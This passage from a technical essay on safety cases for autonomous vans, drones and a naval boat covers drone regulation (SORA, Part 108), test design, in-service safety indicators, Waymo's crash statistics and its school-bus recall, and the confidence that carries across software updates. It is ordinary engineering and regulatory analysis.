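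The fleet of 20 drones in the earlier example would need nine months to support the first target and less than three days to support the second. SORA doesn't generally require an operator to prove the rate this way, but the other evidence it requires is also less demanding at lower levels. At level II, the authority accepts the operator's declaration for much of it. In the European Union, EASA must verify the design at level IV, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, as crewed aircraft do.

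The drone and its software are the same on both routes, but the detour is safer because fewer people are underneath if the software fails. Even if the detour is 12 kilometres long and the direct route is 5, the detour takes the drone over about a fortieth as many people.

The argument now depends on the drone staying over the farmland. SORA has a separate requirement for this, which is stricter when many people live nearby, so the operator needs good evidence for the geofence and for whatever ends the flight if the drone crosses it. The geofence can at least be conventional code. The operator also needs to check the population figure, since a summer festival could put thousands of people in a field that is empty on the map.

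Denney and Pai, in *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*, describe the same trade-off for an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 450 kilograms, between how reliable the developer makes the aircraft and how strictly the operator keeps it away from people. They rate each risk in their hazard log before and after safety measures. For night flights, measures such as warnings to pilots, anti-collision lights and equipment for avoiding other aircraft reduce the risk of a mid-air collision from "high" to "medium".

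In the extracts Denney and Pai publish, the measures never reduce how severe an accident would be, and every hazard ends with the same likelihood grade, whatever its starting grade and whichever measures apply. An assessor should ask why such different measures all work equally well. Denney and Pai don't claim to have shown that they do, because their paper didn't set out to cover whether a real design meets the requirements.

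### Part 108

Part 108, the American rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, is not yet final. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that it would let qualified operators make such flights without a waiver for each case. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet standards accepted by the FAA. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) reports that operators would have to train staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems against cyberattack.

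The FAA published its proposal in August 2025. A presidential order set an April 2026 deadline for the final rule, but that date passed without one. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July. Congress's deadline is 7 December.

The main dispute is over right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. This would reduce what a drone's own detection system has to do, but safety would then depend on pilots seeing small drones in time, and a safety case would need evidence that pilots can do so. The FAA reopened comments on the question in January. A later report by Congress's audit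 office found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

### Certifying a naval boat

Baker and Balfour's *Certifying for Operate Safely* describes how the Royal Navy sought approval for APAC24, a standard 24-foot boat fitted with an autonomy system. In October 2023 the Naval Authority Technical Group certified it to operate under remote control with nobody on board, but only for experiments in limited areas. It was one of the first boats the group had certified in this way.

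The Navy divides a ship's safety argument in two. The engineering team shows that the vessel is "safe to operate", and the Navy shows that its crew will "operate safely". This division became unclear with no crew aboard. An emergency stop that works when the radio link fails is plainly part of the equipment, and keeping other boats out of the trial area is the operator's job, but the engineers had to argue both.

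The standard was goal-based, and nobody had fully defined what would satisfy it, so critics disputed both halves of the argument on subjective grounds. At one demonstration, the trial team had written success criteria for each manoeuvre, but the regulators attending had no specific criteria. A certificate from Lloyd's Register, a company that sets standards for ships, helped little because it covered whether the boat started and stopped on command but not how far it travelled before stopping. Many naval certifiers would also not treat such a certificate as significant evidence.

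Baker and Balfour ask whether a lack of trust leads regulators to demand more from uncrewed boats than from crewed ones. Both worked for the organisations that wanted approval, so they had an interest in the answer. Some extra demand is reasonable, since crewed vessels have centuries of experience behind them and APAC24 had almost none. But if a regulator can't say what evidence would be enough, the developer has no way to supply it. Baker and Balfour propose minimum benchmarks by size and purpose, with room for engineering judgement. For example, a boat of this type travelling at 10 metres per second might be required to stop within 100 metres of losing its link.

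British military systems generally need a safety case under Defence Standard 00-056. Risk must usually be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from 2024, adds requirements for AI throughout its life.

The main American standard, MIL-STD-882E, is more prescriptive. It grades software by how severe a failure would be and how much control the software has. Software that acts by itself and could kill somebody gets the strictest grade, and developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. Analysing a neural network's code would reveal almost nothing about the main danger. Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last rewritten in 2023, requires realistic testing. It also requires senior officials to review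 some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

### Goals or fixed tests

With fixed tests, everyone can compare results, and the developer knows in advance what counts as a pass. Fixed tests are also easy to design for, because if the test always uses the same child-sized dummy, the van's developer can train the network on that dummy. Even an honest developer may pass by luck, since a van that misses 1 person in 100 has an 82% chance of detecting all of the first 20.

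Fixed rules also go out of date. In June NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, a rule that made sense only when every vehicle had a driver.

A regulator can make the tests harder to anticipate by publishing the ranges and keeping the exact values secret. The logical scenario of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle had 160,000 concrete versions. If the van passes 300 versions drawn at random by the assessor, the assessor can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of all 160,000. This protects strongly against tuning the van to a known test, but the van's target is far stricter than 1%.

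Fixed tests are therefore more useful for rejecting vehicles than for approving them. If the van hits a dummy that a competent driver would easily avoid, the assessor should reject it, whatever arguments the safety case contains. If it passes, the assessor still needs those arguments to judge the risks that the tests can't measure.

A goal-based assessment can address those risks only if the assessor knows enough to question the evidence. Assessing a learned component requires people who understand statistics, machine learning and road safety, and developers can often pay them more than regulators can. International talks on virtual testing have not yet settled what qualifications authorities and testing organisations need. An authority without such people should rely more on fixed tests and restrict the van to a few quiet streets, because it has no sound basis for accepting a more ambitious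 argument.

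## Checking the case against operation and after software changes

A safety case describes one version of the van in the town as it was on the day of approval. Afterwards the developer updates the software, the council moves a bus stop, and pedestrians get used to a vehicle without a driver. Any of these changes can make a claim in the safety case false, and the developer needs to find out before somebody is hurt.

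### Turning claims into measurements

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement that tests one claim in the safety case. If it crosses a set threshold, the developer must treat the claim as doubtful. ANSI/UL 4600 uses this term for the measurements it requires in service. An ordinary fleet statistic, such as "hard braking fell by 10%", isn't tied to a specific claim, so nobody knows which part of the argument it affects.

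Fifty vans drive about 100,000 miles a month. The van's safety case makes these predictions for that distance:

| Claim | Indicator | Prediction per month |
|---|---|---|
| The van slows to 7.5 metres per second beside parked vehicles | Times it passes them faster | None |
| It stops within 9.4 metres from that speed | Longest measured stop | 9.4 metres |
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | Missed people whom a second sensor or a reviewer found | At most 200 out of 2 million |
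| People step out in front of it once every 1,000 miles | Recorded step-outs | About 100 |
| It has at most one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles | Serious-injury crashes | 0.01 |

The first four indicators can reveal a problem within weeks, whereas crashes are too rare to serve as an alarm.

Thresholds must allow for chance variation. If the true average is 100 step-outs a month, the count will reach 130 in about 1 month in 440, so 130 is a reasonable alarm level. But if the true average rises to 120, the count has only a 19% chance of reaching 130 in any one month. The developer can catch smaller changes by also setting a threshold for the total over several months.

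After an alarm, the developer should recheck the calculation behind the claim. If people step out 150 times a month, for example, the detector must miss no more than 1 person in 15,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. The developer should also check who was missed. A detector that overlooks the same resident every morning adds only about 25 misses to the monthly count, but it puts that resident in danger every day.

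A single incident can test several claims at once. NHTSA reported that on 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The van's safety argument addresses the same hazard. If the van had such a crash, its developer should check whether it had slowed down, how soon it registered the child and how quickly it braked, even if the injuries were too minor to count against the target.

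### When to take vehicles off the road

A single serious crash doesn't prove that the van misses its target. The fleet drives 1.2 million miles a year, so even if the vans exactly met the target, there would be an 11% chance of at least one serious-injury crash in the first year, but only a 0.7% chance of two or more. It would make statistical sense for the developer to wait for a second crash before acting, but somebody would be injured in the meantime.

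The cause of an incident is usually a better trigger than the number of incidents, and the developer should agree the responses with the regulator before service begins:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An indicator passes its threshold, but the cause is unknown and the other claims still hold | Investigate and stop expanding |
| A safety claim is false in conditions the developer can identify | Remove those conditions from the operational design domain until a repair has been tested |
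| A safety claim is false and the developer can't identify the conditions | Stop driverless operation |

Withdrawing the vehicles can also lead to more crashes if they are safer than the drivers who would replace them. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. If that is right, suspending the whole fleet for a week could lead to nearly one more such crash. Keeping the cars away from schools for an hour each morning and afternoon would add far less risk, so the narrowest restriction that removes the danger is usually the best.

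### A hazard after the impact

Indicators can monitor only the claims that somebody has written down. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

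Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, pulling over caused the second part of the harm, which a hazard analysis that ended at the moment of impact would not have covered.

The van's argument has the same gap, because none of its four claims about step-outs covers what the van does after hitting somebody. The developer could add the claim "after contact with a person, the van stays still until someone has checked that nobody is underneath". To support that claim, the van would need sensors that can recognise such a contact, and it would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump.

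Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA did not mention that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The California Assembly Transportation Committee records that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. Incident reports are useful for checking a safety case only if they include the events that count against it.

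### Waymo's 271.3 million miles

The largest public record of driverless operation comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark based on police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

Two adjustments make the comparison fairer. The first accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 0.5 in the centre, and drive 90% of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 0.14. A taxi fleet that drives half its miles in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 0.30, the rate average drivers would have if they split their miles the same way. Waymo reweights its benchmark this way.

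The other adjustment is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the benchmark must count every human-driven car that crashes. Across the United States in 2022, the police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash rate as the benchmark would make an automated fleet look much worse than it was.

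Waymo publishes rates and percentages for crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, whoever is at fault. They imply roughly these counts:

| Area | Million miles | Crashes expected from average drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| All five | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

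Three crashes in 271.3 million miles is 0.011 per million. Since three is a small number, the true rate could be quite different. An exact 95% interval runs between two extremes:

- **Upper limit.** The expected number of crashes, μ, is so high that three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025 gives μ = 8.77.
- **Lower limit.** The expected number is so low that three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, which gives μ = 0.62.

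Dividing both by 271.3 gives an interval of about 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21. Even at the upper limit, Waymo's cars would have about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers. A faulty benchmark could explain this result alone only if it were more than six times too high.

The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Atlanta's record of no serious-injury crashes appears as a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than average drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same record.

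### How much less the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its three crashes include any fatal ones, so between zero and three were fatal. For a rough comparison, RAND's calculation used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles.

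| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% interval per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–1.4 |
| 1 | 0.01–2.1 |
| 2 | 0.09–2.7 |
| 3 | 0.2–3.2 |

Every interval includes the national rate of 1.09, so this record alone isn't enough to tell whether Waymo's cars are much less deadly than average drivers or somewhat more deadly. The comparison is also crude, because the national rate includes freeways and counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles.

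Waymo cites its simulated reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the result depends on the simulator and covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal new kinds of fatal mistakes that the software might make.

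More driving would help if the fleet really is much safer. If Waymo reached a billion miles with two fatal crashes, the upper limit would be about 7, compared with roughly 11 expected deaths. Reaching a billion miles would take about three and a half more years at 4 million miles a week.

### Can outsiders trust the comparison?

Waymo had an interest in the result, and it chose the methods and carried out the analysis. But NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, and Waymo publishes the identification number of each one, along with its mileage by area, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. They can't easily check whether a report is complete, as the Cruise case showed.

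The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) sets out good practice for such comparisons, such as reporting crash rates per mile rather than miles between crashes. Waymo's studies follow it and have passed peer review. The checklist makes methodological choices harder to hide, but it has the same lead author as Waymo's own benchmark study, so following it isn't the same as an independent evaluation. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo's June release that consistent results across locations help support the conclusions.

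The insurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. These studies aren't fully independent either, because three of the six people who wrote the first one also worked on Waymo's crash studies.

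Human drivers don't report every crash to the police. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo corrects the human benchmark for an estimated 32% that go unreported. The corrected benchmark is 3.77 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, so objections to the correction don't affect the figure of 3 against 58.

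Waymo's count could rise, because it marks a crash as "unknown" if the police report hasn't arrived by publication. Five more serious crashes would raise the upper limit to 0.06 per million miles, still well below 0.21.

**Changing software and cities.** The total combines many software versions, and a recent version could be worse than the old ones. The previous data release covered just over 220 million miles and also implied three serious-injury crashes. The next 50 million or so miles therefore seem to have added none, where average drivers would have had eight to ten. Those recent miles alone support a rate below about 0.06 per million with 95% confidence. They can't support a claim about a single release, or about a new city with snow, because Waymo's current cities get hardly any.

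The benchmark's mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also describes average drivers, so beating it by a large margin doesn't prove that the cars drive as well as a careful and competent person.

The record also includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car. This matches how vehicles are counted in police records, but it omits harm a Waymo car causes without contact, for example if another driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist.

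Finally, a Waymo car may have no driver or passenger to injure, which could lower its count of injury crashes. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the Waymo car.

### What other operators disclose

The federal crash-reporting order also applies to other operators of automated driving systems, but calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how many miles the cars drove and where. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) provides some of this information for California, reporting the yearly mileage of companies with test permits and the incidents in which a safety driver took control. According to the Assembly's transportation committee, nearly half of those miles had no driver.

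These reports show how much testing takes place, but they can't support a comparison like Waymo's because companies test in different places and cautious safety drivers take control more often than careless ones. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said he hoped other companies would follow Waymo in publishing detailed crash and mileage data. If the van's developer publishes such data, it should include miles by district and software version from the first day, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

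### The school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses while the company was reporting low crash rates.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on. The danger came from combining the feature with the new prediction method, though each was reasonable on its own.

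- **22 September 2025.** Waymo's monitoring found a car that had slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued past its extended stop arm. The company later identified this as the first known event.
- **17 October.** NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. The agency noted that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week and considered earlier incidents likely.
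- **30 October.** Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Engineers had found the cause that month while investigating a rise in such events.
- **5–17 November.** Waymo installed the new software in stages.
- **24 November.** Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin's school district had requested. The district had documented 19 illegal passes.
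- **10 December.** Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service around schools because it believed the update was sufficient. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five violations followed Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. This early evidence against the update was ambiguous because some of those cars may not yet have had it. Clearer evidence followed when The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three illegal passes in Austin after 17 November. By late January the district had documented 23 in all, according to Education Week (2026).

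At least one later pass had a different immediate cause. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Changing how the software treats priority vehicles could not have prevented that. The safety case needs to show that the car stays stopped until the bus's signals are off, with separate evidence for each way this could fail.

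On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the software update, and that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

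Illegal passes continued after the update, but it may still have made them less common. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the fleet later doubled its weekly mileage. If the cars met five times as many stopped buses after the update as before, there would be 25% more incidents after it even if it prevented three-quarters of the illegal passes.

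The rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus would settle this. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had, what measures the company used to assess safety, and what could lead it to ground the fleet (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). By the test-length formula, about 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail fewer than 1 time in 1,000. A lack of citations is weaker evidence, because somebody has to record and report a pass for it to lead to a citation, and because fewer school buses run when schools close for the summer.

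Once Waymo knew the cause, it should have restricted driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had shown that the repair worked. Its Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which helps to estimate the overall risk, but a careful and competent driver stops every time.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 100 school buses a year, and 1 pass in 1,000 led to a serious injury. That would add 0.1 serious-injury crashes a year. At 4 million miles a week and its long-run rate of such crashes, the fleet would otherwise have about 2.3 a year, so the increase would be about 4%. Nobody could detect this in the crash data, but all the added risk would fall on children at bus stops.

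Some failures cause harm that crash data do not capture. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. If a patient dies because a driverless car delays an ambulance, the car's crash rate stays the same. The van's developer therefore needs a separate indicator, such as how many seconds its vans delay emergency vehicles.

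NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a design that isn't good enough even though nothing has broken. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the letter's main target, although the agency addressed it to all developers of driverless systems.

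In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the company had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, and that the ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The second of the two recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

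The 271.3-million-mile comparison covers only surface streets, so nobody could have predicted the freeway problem from it. Removing freeways from the domain was the right kind of response, because the developer knew where the claim was false but didn't yet have a reliable fix.

### What old miles prove about new software

Crash counts accumulate too slowly to judge a single release. Waymo's faulty August release was in wide use for about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, before the correction began to reach the cars. At the company's long-run rate, that distance would produce 0.15 serious-injury crashes on average. A release with ten times that rate would still have had a 21% chance of producing none.

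Developers therefore compare the new version with the old one before releasing it. A *regression test* repeats earlier tests to check that the new version still passes them. This works well for known problems, and developers should add a test after every incident. But testing can miss an unexpected interaction between two functions. Waymo's tests before the August release either didn't include a car waiting long enough beside a school bus or failed to reveal the fault.

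A developer can also replay recorded sensor data through the new software. Suppose the van's developer replays a month of driving, in which the vans passed 2 million people:

| | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Missed by the old version | 180 |
| Missed by the new version | 120 |
| Missed by both | 70 |
| Missed only by the old version | 110 |
| Missed only by the new version | 50 |

The new detector misses a third fewer people, but it also misses 50 whom the old one detected. If many of those 50 are wheelchair users, the developer should reject the update despite the better average. People whom neither version detected will appear in the table only if another sensor or a reviewer found them.

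Replay becomes unreliable once the new version would have acted differently. If the new version brakes 0.2 seconds later from 7.5 metres per second, the van stops 1.5 metres further on. The recording still shows the street from the old position, and the recorded pedestrian can't react to the van's new movement. Replay can show engineers that braking would start too late, but they need a simulator or a track to find out what would happen next.

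Statistical methods can carry some evidence across an update if the assessor can justify a belief about how the two versions compare. Conservative Bayesian inference, for example, can start from the belief that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the current van meets its target, and 98% confident that each monthly update leaves it no more dangerous. Without assuming that these doubts are independent, the assessor can be sure of at least this much confidence after one update:

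1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 93%

After twelve updates without new evidence, the figure falls to 1 − 0.05 − 12 × 0.02 = 71%. Because the doubt from each update accumulates, a developer who updates often needs either very strong evidence for each update or new driving evidence to restore confidence.

The 98% also needs support. Under the rule for a developer's past record, (n + 1)/(n + 2), reaching that figure would take 48 earlier updates, all harmless, or four years of monthly releases. The developer would have to know that each one was harmless, and serious crashes are far too rare for 100,000 miles per version to show that. The earlier updates would also have to be similar to the new one, because correcting a street name on the map is poor evidence about retraining the detector.

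A staged release limits the damage if the belief is wrong. The developer could install the new version in 5 of the 50 vans for a week. Those vans would drive about 2,000 miles and pass some 40,000 people, of whom the detector may miss 4. If it missed 15, the developer could restore the old version before installing the new one in the other 45 vans. The five vans would need to cover the same kinds of streets as the whole fleet. An update released in August would need another check when the schools reopened.
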